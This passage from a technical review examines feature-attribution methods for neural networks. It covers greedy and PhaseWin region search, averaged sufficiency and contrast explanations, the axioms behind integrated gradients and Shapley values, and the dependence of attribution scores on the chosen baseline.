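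| Florence-2, correctly detected objects in COCO | 0.77 | 0.75 | not reported |

A larger computing budget does not always explain greedy search's lead. Gu and colleagues allowed RISE 5,000 runs per image, while greedy search used about 1,700 for classification and 2,500 for detection. Chen and colleagues gave RISE only 500 runs against 1,660 for their own method, so their comparison is less even.

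The lead is largest, in relative terms, on misclassified images, where monotonicity fails most clearly. One likely reason is that greedy search can rank regions that favour a competing class last, which keeps the insertion curve high for longer. Averaging over random masks is less suited to this because most masks contain both helpful and harmful regions.

The scores don't measure how close greedy search comes to the best possible ranking, which is what the theorem was supposed to guarantee. With 50 regions, there are too many rankings to try them all. There is some evidence that better rankings exist. On COCO objects that Grounding DINO had failed to detect, a search that takes less computation, which Gu and colleagues call PhaseWin, reached an average insertion score of 0.216, compared with 0.210 for greedy search. That difference is small, but greedy search falls short of the best possible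 average by at least that much.

### The premises that replaced submodularity

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the 2024 score, no longer claim the guarantee. In the current text of the extended version, they present a revised method called LIMA and assume neither submodularity nor monotonicity. They say submodular optimisation inspired the search, and they rely on experiments to support the method. LIMA weights consistency at 20 and collaboration at 5, so the theorem about F no longer covers even these two terms. With unequal weights, their sum can be submodular only if consistency is submodular by itself.

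Researchers still cite the theorem as motivation. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use LIMA's search to train classifiers to rely on the same parts of an image after it has been flipped or rotated. They mention the guarantee for monotone submodular functions but say they do not assume strict submodularity or rely on the guarantee, though they still call their objective a "submodular function". As a safeguard, they train only on search results from images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, and only when the selected regions cover a small area.

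Gu and colleagues instead looked for new assumptions under which a guarantee would hold for PhaseWin. Greedy search re-evaluates every remaining region at every step. PhaseWin evaluates them all once, accepts the best, sets aside the weak ones and then re-evaluates only a short list of promising regions. When the gains on that list drop sharply, it evaluates all the remaining regions again. On correctly classified images with CLIP ViT-L/14, PhaseWin halved the number of runs and lowered the insertion score from 0.82 to 0.80.

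Their main premise is that the regions form blocks, such as all the regions that show a fish's head. The first region from a block brings a large gain, and further regions from the same block add little. Formally,

F(S) = Φ(blocks that S touches) + R(S),

where Φ is monotone and submodular and adding a region raises R by less than a small number ε. Under this premise, and further conditions on how the search prunes, PhaseWin's first k regions reach at least C · (F(S\*) − kε), where S\* is the best set of k regions for F. With cautious pruning, C approaches the familiar 1 − 1/e. A second theorem states that the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of regions if the number of blocks stays fixed. It needs ε to be smaller than the gain from any new block.

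These premises conflict with the identity that Gu and colleagues used to rule out submodularity. By that identity, a region's gain is the same whether it is added first or last. A region added first opens its block and gains more than ε. If the block also contains another region, adding this region last gains less than ε, because the block is already open. The two gains cannot be equal, so no block can contain more than one region.

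If each block contains one region, the bound on the number of runs is quadratic in the number of regions, as it is for greedy search. The gain from any region also varies by less than 2ε, so F must be almost additive. The new premises then nearly reduce to the degenerate case.

Dropping the condition on ε removes the contradiction but weakens the guarantee. Every block with more than one region is then worth less than ε, while the bound subtracts ε for each of the k regions.

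PhaseWin is faster than greedy search in practice, although these theorems do not explain why. With Grounding DINO, increasing the number of regions from 50 to 100 raised PhaseWin's average number of runs from 537 to 1,193 and greedy search's from 2,549 to 10,100. With Florence-2 and 50 regions, PhaseWin used only about 14% fewer runs than greedy search on COCO.

PhaseWin also scores well below greedy search on some images. In 13.1% of 27,000 comparisons on classified images, greedy search scored more than 10 insertion points higher (on a scale of 100). These cases made up more than half of its total advantage. Gu and colleagues attribute them to unstable rankings, in which a region's early gain poorly predicts its later gain. However, the 13.1% figure counts large score differences and doesn't measure instability. Their evidence for the explanation comes from the three images with the largest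 differences, where cutting the image into fewer regions brought PhaseWin close to greedy search.

Even a valid guarantee for F would not automatically imply anything about v. Gu and colleagues prove this with regions arranged in a row, where v(S) counts the neighbouring pairs with one member in S and one outside it. This v is submodular, but a set and its complement always have the same value and v(all) is 0, so F is 0 for every set and cannot guide the search. A search that adds regions from left to right never raises v above 1, while selecting every other region gives n − 1.

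To exclude such cases, they add a premise that F stays between two linear functions of v:

λ₁v(S) + b₁ ≤ F(S) ≤ λ₂v(S) + b₂.

Such constants always exist, because there are finitely many sets. The resulting guarantee for v is useful only if the two lines are close together, and Gu and colleagues do not estimate the constants for any network.

The row of regions is artificial, since the full image has a value of 0, but the same problem arises when v is monotone. In the three-input example, replacing x₂ with 1.01x₂ inside the maximum leaves F additive, with contributions of 2, 1.02 and 1 from inputs 1, 2 and 3. Greedy selection on F therefore finds the best pair under F, {1,2}. However, the network's response to {1,2} is 1.01, about half its response of 2 to {1,3}.

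## Explanations averaged over all inputs

The scores in the previous section are each computed for a single image, and in general they don't satisfy monotonicity or diminishing returns. Bassan and colleagues proved that certain scores averaged over all inputs are monotone for every classifier, including neural networks. If the input features are also statistically independent, one of these averaged scores has increasing returns and another has diminishing returns.

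### Four value functions

These value functions measure how often a set of features settles the predicted class. They use no fixed baseline. Instead they draw complete inputs z from a distribution and keep those that agree with the input x on certain features. Bassan and colleagues call a function local if it concerns one input and global if it is an average:

- Local sufficiency is the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S.
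- Global sufficiency is the average of local sufficiency over inputs x from the same distribution.
- Local contrast is the probability that f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z agrees with x outside S. Here S contains the features that may change.
- Global contrast is the average of local contrast.

An explanation is a set whose value reaches a chosen threshold δ, and smaller sets are better.

The local functions are irregular even for tiny models. Take f = x₁ OR x₂ with two independent fair bits, and the input (0,1), which has class 1. With nothing fixed, a random input has class 1 with probability ¾. Fixing x₁ = 0 lowers this to ½, so local sufficiency is not monotone. Local contrast isn't either: it is ½ when only x₂ may change but ¼ when both may. (Bassan and colleagues print one minus these contrast values, which does not affect the conclusion.)

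The gain from adding a feature can also both rise and fall within one example, depending on which features are already in the set. For f = (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ at the input (1,1,1), adding feature 1 increases local sufficiency by ⅛ if the set is empty, by 0 if it already contains only feature 2, and by ¼ if it already contains only feature 3.

### Why averaging helps

Consider all inputs that share the same values on S, and suppose that a fraction p of them has class 1. Each of these has a local sufficiency of p, and each of the others has 1 − p, so the group's average is p² + (1 − p)². Revealing another feature t splits the group into two subgroups, with shares P₁ and P₀ and class-1 fractions g₁ and g₀. Because the average is a convex function of p, the split cannot lower it. The exact gain is

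2 · P₁P₀ · (g₁ − g₀)²,

which is never negative. In the OR example, revealing x₁ lowers the local sufficiency of (0,1) by ¼ but raises that of the other three inputs by ¼ each, so global sufficiency rises by ⅛. With more than two classes, the sum of the squared class fractions plays the same role. None of this requires independence.

Increasing returns come from a second use of the square. If another feature i is already known, the effect of t on the class fraction can differ between the values of i, and the gain averages the squares of these effects. If i is unknown, the effects average out first and the gain is the square of their mean, which cannot be larger. For independent binary features, knowing i increases the gain from t by the average over groups of

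2 · P₁P₀ · Q₁Q₀ · (g₁₁ − g₁₀ − g₀₁ + g₀₀)²,

where Q₁ and Q₀ are the probabilities of the two values of i. The bracket is an interaction, so redundancy and mutual need both produce increasing returns. The argument requires independence because the shares P₁ and P₀ must stay the same once i is known.

Global contrast needs no separate proof, because the contrast of S is 1 minus the sufficiency of all the other features. Adding a feature to S removes it from the others, so increasing returns for sufficiency become diminishing returns for contrast.

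The three-input example shows both patterns if its inputs are independent fair bits and its outputs 0, 1 and 2 count as classes.

| Features in S | Local sufficiency at (1,1,1) | Global sufficiency | Global contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| {1} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| {2} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {1,2} | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
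| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | 5/8 |

Feature 1 adds 1/8 to global sufficiency if it comes first, 1/4 if it comes second and 3/8 if it comes third. In those positions, it adds 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8 to global contrast, respectively.

### Searching for small explanations

Monotonicity alone is enough to find a set of features from which none can be removed without the value falling below δ. The search starts with all features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the value least, stopping when any further removal would take the value below δ. Because the function is monotone, no smaller subset of the result can reach δ either. On a fixed dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model, and the network needs to classify each input only once.

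The result is not necessarily the smallest explanation overall, and it may be one of very many. For a majority vote over 51 independent fair bits, with a suitable δ, every set of 26 features is an explanation of this kind, so there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ of them.

Bassan and colleagues approximate the smallest explanation by greedy selection, stopping when the value reaches δ instead of after a fixed number of steps. (The paper's pseudocode stops both searches slightly too early. The proofs need the versions described here.) *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this task as the dual of the one in the 1978 theorem, because the task here fixes the value and minimises the size. If k features can reach δ, diminishing returns again ensure that each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so the number of steps grows like k times a logarithm.

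For contrastive sets, Bassan and colleagues state that the greedy set exceeds the smallest one by a factor of at most

O( ln( v(all) / minᵢ v({i}) ) ),

where v is global contrast and O hides a fixed multiple. They bound this by O(ln |D|) for a dataset D of |D| inputs, and call it a constant because the dataset is fixed. For sufficient sets, with v as global sufficiency, they state a factor of

O( 1/(1 − κ) + ln( v(all) / minᵢ v({i}) ) ), where κ = 1 − minᵢ [v(all) − v(all without i)] / [v({i}) − v(∅)].

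The factor for sufficient sets cannot be right as stated. With increasing returns, a feature's last gain is at least as large as its first, so κ is at most 0 and 1/(1 − κ) is at most 1. For two classes, global sufficiency is never below ½, so the logarithm is at most 0.7. Greedy selection would therefore always come within a fixed multiple of the smallest set.

A counterexample is a model whose inputs are fair, independent bits and which usually outputs whether two particular bits differ. In about a quarter of cases, one value is more common by a wide margin among the many other bits, and the model outputs that value instead. The two particular bits together have a global sufficiency of about 0.78, which is enough for δ = 0.75. But neither adds anything without the other, while each of the other bits adds a little. Greedy selection therefore takes all the other bits first. Together they reach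 only about 0.63, so it has to add the two particular bits as well and returns every feature.

Calculating κ for this model involves dividing by zero, but making the two bits very slightly unfair avoids this without changing the outcome. The fraction in κ is probably upside down. Inverting it gives a very large factor here, which fits both the behaviour of the search and the bound of Bian and colleagues. For increasing returns, that bound equals the submodularity ratio γ, which is 0 in this model.

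Bassan and colleagues state that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of a single prediction's smallest explanation within any bounded factor. For contrastive sets, it is already hard to tell whether an explanation exists. The claim is too strong for sufficient sets, because the set of all n features always suffices and is at most n times too large. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) shows, more accurately, that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this trivial factor in general unless P = NP. These results concern the worst case, whereas *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* presents an efficient algorithm whose guarantee for single predictions covers most inputs, provided that the inputs are uniformly random.

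### When features depend on each other

Both approximation theorems assume independent features as well as a fixed dataset, although Bassan and colleagues note that datasets can contain complex dependencies. For dependent data, they show only that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for contrastive sets achieves an approximation factor below about ln |D|.

If a dataset's features are exactly independent, every combination of feature values must occur in it, so n features that each take at least two values require at least 2ⁿ rows, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 features. The proof bounds the logarithm by ln(|D|²), which is then at least 1.39n. Returning all the features gives an explanation at most n times as large as necessary, so the bound in terms of |D| is vacuous whenever the features are exactly independent.

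Increasing returns can fail when features are dependent, even in a simple case. Suppose a model uses only feature 1, a fair random bit, and feature 2 is an exact copy of it. The table compares global sufficiency in this case with its value when the two features are independent fair bits.

| Features in S | Feature 2 copies feature 1 | Features are independent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
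| {2} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

When feature 2 is a copy of feature 1, it adds ½ to the empty set but 0 to the set containing feature 1. These diminishing returns violate supermodularity. When the features are independent, feature 2 adds 0 in both cases, and supermodularity holds. The copy also breaks the result for contrastive sets. Neither feature can change while the other stays fixed, so each has a global contrast of 0, but together they have a global contrast of ½.

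Greedy selection on the copied data may return {2}, even though the model never reads feature 2. This explanation is correct about the data, where feature 2 does determine the prediction, but it misdescribes how the model works.

Bassan and colleagues call independence necessary based on one counterexample, which uses the same model with a weaker correlation. In it, feature 2 adds 0.08 if it is added first but 0 if it is added after feature 1. More generally, for every distribution with dependent features, some model violates supermodularity. If other features carry information about feature i, they raise the global sufficiency of some model that reads only feature i, but they add nothing once feature i is in the set. Independence is therefore necessary for a theorem that covers all models, but some individual models satisfy supermodularity without it. For example, a classifier that always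 predicts the same class has a global sufficiency of 1 for every set, whatever the data.

### Pixels, words and single decisions

Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and the word "New" makes "York" much more likely to follow. In photographs and text, this redundancy reduces the gain from features added later, while interactions in the network increase it, so global sufficiency probably has neither increasing nor diminishing returns. Bassan and colleagues report no experiments, so the size of the departure in trained networks is unknown.

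Drawing each region of an image from a different photograph would make the regions independent. The theorems would then apply, but the average would describe the network's behaviour on mosaics unlike its training images. Methods that estimate Shapley values often assume independence too.

The result that needs only monotonicity still holds when features are dependent, but on a dataset of photographs it is uninformative. There, z must match x exactly on the chosen features, and two photographs almost never share an identical region. The only match for x is then almost always x itself, so every single region has a global sufficiency of about 1. The search returns one of these regions, but the choice gives no information about the network. A generative model of images could supply more matching inputs, but the sufficiency values would then be estimates. Bassan and colleagues leave open how to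 guarantee minimality when the values contain errors.

A global explanation also uses the same features for every input. This works for a table of loan applications, where "income" means the same thing in every row, but it works poorly for images and text, because an object can appear anywhere in a picture and the seventh word of a sentence has no fixed role.

Even with suitable features, the average can hide differences between explanations of a single decision. In the three-input example, {1,2} and {1,3} have the same global sufficiency of ¾. For the input (1,1,1), however, {1,3} determines the output, while {1,2} leaves both outputs equally likely.

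Averaging over all inputs is least informative about rare decisions. If a fraud detector flags 1% of payments, the empty set has a global sufficiency of 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98. At δ = 0.95, the smallest sufficient explanation of the detector therefore contains no features. For a flagged payment, however, the local sufficiency of that explanation is only 0.01.

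## Completeness and the axioms that single out one method

Attributions explain one decision at a time, unlike explanations averaged over all inputs. Their best-known guarantee is completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the network's output for the input x minus its output for the baseline x′. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both have this property. Theorems also state that each is the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms.

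### Two proofs of completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradient along the way. The score of part i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Let g(t) be the network's output at x′ + t(x − x′). By the chain rule, g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the partial derivatives taken at that point, so the scores add up to the integral of g′(t) from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral is g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

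The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It adds the parts one at a time, records how much each raises v, and averages these gains over all possible orders. In the order 1, 2, 3, the gains add up to

[v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({1,2}) − v({1})] + [v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2})].

The intermediate values cancel, which leaves v({1,2,3}) − v(∅). This is true for every order, so the averages also sum to this difference. The proof does not use gradients and holds for every value function.

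For the three-input example, the gains are:

| Order | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Integrated gradients follows the path (t, t, t). The second term of f, ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1), is flat for the first half of this path and then rises with slope 1 in both x₁ and x₃, so it contributes ½ to each of those inputs' attributions. But the first term, max(x₁, x₂), has no gradient anywhere on the path, because x₁ = x₂ throughout.

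Software returns a number anyway. With the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the scores are (½, 1, ½) if the network computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and (3/2, 0, ½) if it uses x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If ReLU has slope c at 0, the first version gives (½ + c, 1 − c, ½).

All of these add up to 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ stays at 0 along the path, so the slope that multiplies it does not affect the total, and completeness does not determine which slope to use. The two versions also violate implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same scores. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) states that inputs which affect the output only through their maximum get equal scores from a zero baseline. For max(x₁, x₂) on its own, the scores are c and 1 − c, so the claim holds for c = ½ but not for the usual convention.

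### What a uniqueness theorem proves

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four axioms, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) applies to explanations of models:

- Efficiency is another name for completeness: the scores add up to v(all) − v(∅).
- Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- The dummy axiom gives a score of 0 to a part that never changes v.
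- Symmetry gives equal scores to two parts that always have the same effect on v.

The proof splits v into simple pieces. For each nonempty set S of parts, let u_S be 1 when all the parts in S are present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom, symmetry and efficiency together require that u_S be scored by dividing 1 equally among the parts in S. Every value function that is 0 when no parts are present is a weighted sum of these pieces, so linearity determines its scores. In the three-input example, v = u₁ + u₂ − u₁₂ + u₁₃. Input 1 therefore gets 1 − ½ + ½ = 1, input 2 gets 1 − ½ = ½, and input 3 gets ½.

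Anyone who wants all four properties must therefore use the Shapley value, but the theorem doesn't show that these properties are desirable. It also doesn't rule out integrated gradients, because it covers only methods that depend on v, which contains the outputs for masked inputs, while integrated gradients also uses outputs for inputs between these. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that if the four axioms are stated for f instead of v, infinitely many methods satisfy them for continuous inputs.

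These methods can disagree even on simple functions. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1,3) with baseline (0,0), integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value gives ½ to each, because neither input has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (2,2), the Shapley value also divides the output equally, but integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) find the integrated gradients answer fairer because x₁ enters the product 100 times. But a user who wants to know what happens when an input is missing has reason to prefer the equal split, since setting either input to 0 makes the product 0.

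### Corrections to the uniqueness proofs

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is unique, but the two claims they relied on turned out to be false as stated. The first claim was that only path methods and averages of them satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. A path method adds up the gradient along a path, straight or not, on which each input moves from its baseline value to its actual value without turning back. The second claim was that among methods with a single path, only integrated gradients preserves symmetry.

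The first relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project among its users. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) pointed out that this theorem assumes a smooth cost that never falls as demand rises, and shares that are never negative. Neither assumption suits neural networks, and without them other methods also satisfy the axioms.

For example, suppose f = x₁x₂, the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (1,1). The path goes once around the unit square (right, up, left, down), then right and up to the input. Input 1 gets −1 because the path moves left while x₂ is 1 and moves right only while x₂ is 0. Input 2 gets +2. The scores add up to 1 and the method satisfies the other three axioms, but input 1 has a negative score even though raising it never lowers f on the square.

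Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores if f never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. Only averages of path methods then satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley value is such an average because it averages over the n! paths that switch the inputs one at a time, so the repaired theorem does not distinguish the Shapley value from integrated gradients.

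The second claim failed because the symmetry axiom restricts the path only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines. As Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021, a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn excluded such paths by requiring that scores not depend on units, so that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves them unchanged. They presented three further characterisations as well:

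| Methods considered | Axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single path | Symmetry and independence from units |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, independence from units, and proportionality: if f depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is 0, scores are proportional to the inputs |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom, non-decreasing positivity, and symmetric monotonicity: if one function is everywhere at least as steep in input i as another is in input j, input i's score per unit of change is at least as large |
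| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions only | A fixed way of dividing products such as x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, and scores for polynomial approximations that converge to the scores for f |

Each list includes at least one axiom that a user could reasonably reject. For example, proportionality makes sense for dividing a return among investors who contributed different amounts, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for explanations.

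Other uniqueness claims have needed corrections too. Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem for integrated gradients also borrows from cost sharing, and Lundstrom and colleagues repaired it in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi had already found an error in the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, a popular family of explanations based on Shapley values. That paper dropped the symmetry axiom as redundant, but a method that always adds the inputs in the order 1, 2, 3 satisfies the remaining axioms and violates symmetry, since it gives all the credit for x₁x₂x₃ to input 3.

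Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a smooth function has little curvature, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom must give scores close to the gradient multiplied by x − x′. The bound on the difference grows with the function's maximum curvature, which is infinite at the kink of a ReLU. They propose smoothing the network first, but light smoothing leaves the curvature very large, so the theorem barely restricts explanations of ReLU networks.

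Their theorem also assumes that functions with nearly equal values get nearly equal scores, which rules out integrated gradients. The function sin(n(x₁ − x₂))/n never exceeds 1/n in size, yet for the input (1,1) and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of 1 and −1 for every n.

### Kinks, jumps and finite steps

The corrected theorems cover networks built from ReLUs, max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window) and smooth layers, which include most image classifiers. But the theorems apply only where integrated gradients exists, and the original completeness proof overlooks this condition. It assumes that f is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space, meaning that the points where f has a kink have no volume. A line has no volume either, so f can have a kink at every point on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with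 input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), where the inputs tie as they do in the three-input example.

Such ties can occur in real images. In a uniform patch of sky, neighbouring pixels stay equal along the whole path from a black baseline, so a max-pooling layer may have to break a tie between them. This probably matters little in a picture, because it only moves credit between neighbouring positions, but it matters more in a table where two columns with equal values mean different things.

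Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation removes the ties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that if softplus replaces ReLU, the scores converge to those of the original network as softplus gets sharper, provided that almost none of the path lies on kinks. In the three-input example, softplus gives (1, ½, ½) no matter how sharp it is or how we write the maximum, because its slope at 0 is always ½. A smooth approximation with a different slope at 0 would change the scores. Many language models already use smooth activation functions, so they avoid the problem.

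Jumps in the output are more serious because they break completeness. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and their output can jump where the selection changes. If a function switches from 0 to 1 halfway along the path, its gradient is 0 on both sides of the jump, so the integrated gradients add up to 0 instead of 1. The Shapley value is still complete in this case.

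Software also replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the total that completeness requires. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) justifies this check by proving that the discrepancy equals the numerical error in the total.

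However, errors in individual scores can cancel. For ReLU(x₁ − ½) − ReLU(x₂ − ½) at (1,1) with a zero baseline, the correct scores are ½ and −½. A single step using the gradient at the input gives 1 and −1. These have the correct sum of 0, but each is twice the correct score.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this problem in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). The gradient of a ReLU network is constant between kinks, so they located every kink on the path and calculated the integral exactly. They then tested three networks on CIFAR-10 images, using enough steps for the approximate scores to roughly add up. These scores still differed from the exact ones by 24%, 25% and 45% on average.

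Correcting the approximation error takes little computation. To get reliably within 5% of the exact scores, the usual sum needed between 137 and 269 steps on average, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two endpoints half weight, needed between 92 and 223.

Recent work still tends to check only the total of the scores. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) reports that the total was within 5% in 96% and 98% of cases for two networks that predict properties of porous crystals, using 256 steps, and in over 99% with 512. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that the total settled after about 500 steps for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and it used 1,000 steps for Qwen. The individual scores may be less accurate than these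 figures suggest.

### The choice of baseline

Even exact scores depend on the baseline. If we change the baseline in the three-input example from (0,0,0) to (1,0,0), both methods give (0, 0, 1). Input 1, which had the highest Shapley value, now gets 0 because it no longer differs from the baseline.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats each integrated-gradients score as the product of the input's distance from the baseline and the gradient accumulated along the path. When the distance is 0, so is the score. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the black pixels of a blackbird therefore get no credit with a black baseline. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, most of the credit goes to edges and texture, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Each baseline thus implies a different definition of missing information, a connection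 that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explores for image classifiers.

Averaging the scores over several baselines makes them less dependent on any single baseline. The averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the average output for the baselines. In the three-input example, an equal mix of (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) gives Shapley values of (½, ¼, ¾), which add up to 3/2. But the user still has to choose which baselines to include and how to weight them.

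*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect on 500 photographs with the image classifier ResNet18. The table shows insertion area minus deletion area, so higher is better. Guided and spectral integrated gradients replace the straight path with other paths.

| Method | All-zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
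| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline almost doubles the score of integrated gradients and changes its ranking. It scores well below the guided version when the baseline is an all-zero image, but slightly above it when the baseline is a blurred copy of the input. Picard and colleagues found that insertion and deletion curves depend on a baseline of their own, so the measurement doesn't prove that blurring is the right choice.

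Changing the path also affects which theorems apply. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) states that methods using other paths still satisfy the original axioms, except possibly symmetry. This is true when the path is fixed in advance. A method that adapts the path to the network still satisfies completeness but generally does not satisfy linearity, because the path for the sum of two networks differs from the path for either one.

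There may be no single correct baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of chaotic weather, and found that changing the baseline changed which variables looked important. It concludes that neither result is wrong, because they answer different questions.

### Many Shapley values

The Shapley value depends on how v represents missing parts, and Shapley's theorem takes v as given. Take again the model that outputs feature 1, a fair random bit, and never reads feature 2, its exact copy. Three common value functions give different Shapley values for the input (1,1):

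| How v fills in missing features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the fixed baseline (0,0) | 1 | 0 |
| From randomly drawn examples | ½ | 0 |
| From examples that agree with the features shown | ¼ | ¼ |

All three rows satisfy Shapley's axioms. In the last row, feature 2 gets credit because revealing it also reveals feature 1. Feature 2 is a dummy feature of the model but not of v, so the dummy axiom does not prevent a misleading score.

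Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, yet the method in the last row gave non-zero scores to the other seven, which get 0 with a fixed baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten of the last row's scores identical, because each value would then be unique to one patient, and revealing any single feature would identify the patient and determine the prediction.

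The theorem does establish how to divide the credit once v is fixed, so their conclusion that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" is too strong. But the theorem doesn't help with choosing v, and that choice determines whether the scores describe what the model uses or what the features reveal about its output.

### What the axioms can exclude

The axiomatic approach can be defended without a uniqueness theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any single method is best, and they value axioms partly for exposing faults in existing methods. For f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with input 2 and baseline 0, the plain gradient gives a score of 0, although the output rises from 0 to 1. Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer, scores x₁x₂x₃ at (1,1,1) as (¼, ¼, ½) if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and as (½, ¼, ¼) if it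 multiplies the last two first. Both faults can be found without knowing the correct explanation of any real prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found that experiments could not separate the faults of an explanation from those of the model or of unnatural test images. When they applied their method, integrated gradients, to a network for screening drug molecules, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led them to a flaw in the network's architecture. That discovery did not depend on integrated gradients being the only method that satisfies the axioms.

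However, the axioms still allow many methods. The path around the square satisfies all the axioms in the original claim about path methods. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that a complete method can still mislead a user about how the output responds to a change. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend publishing the assumptions behind a set of scores, including the value function, the baseline and the path, along with the scores.

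## Impossibility theorems for attribution

People often take a high attribution score to mean that changing the input would change the output, and a score of zero to mean that it would not. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on survival. But an input with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the output. For example, if two inputs each raise the output by 1 alone but cancel when combined, both have a Shapley value of zero.

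Two inputs with equal scores can also affect the output differently when changed slightly. In the three-input example, inputs 2 and 3 both have a Shapley value of ½ at (1,1,1). Lowering input 3 to 0.9 lowers the output from 2 to 1.9, but lowering input 2 to 0.9 changes nothing, because input 1 still determines the maximum. The random-guessing result of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that this problem affects every complete and linear method, however the scores are read.

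### The premises

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one input changes by at most δ and the others stay fixed. In algorithmic recourse, for example, a rejected loan applicant asks whether to raise or lower some quantity. A doctor checking for spurious features asks whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all.

The theorem has three premises:

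- The method is complete and satisfies a weak form of linearity: if f is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both qualify.
- The baseline has some chance of lying outside the range that interests the user. A black image usually does.
- The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour within the range, it contains functions that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere.

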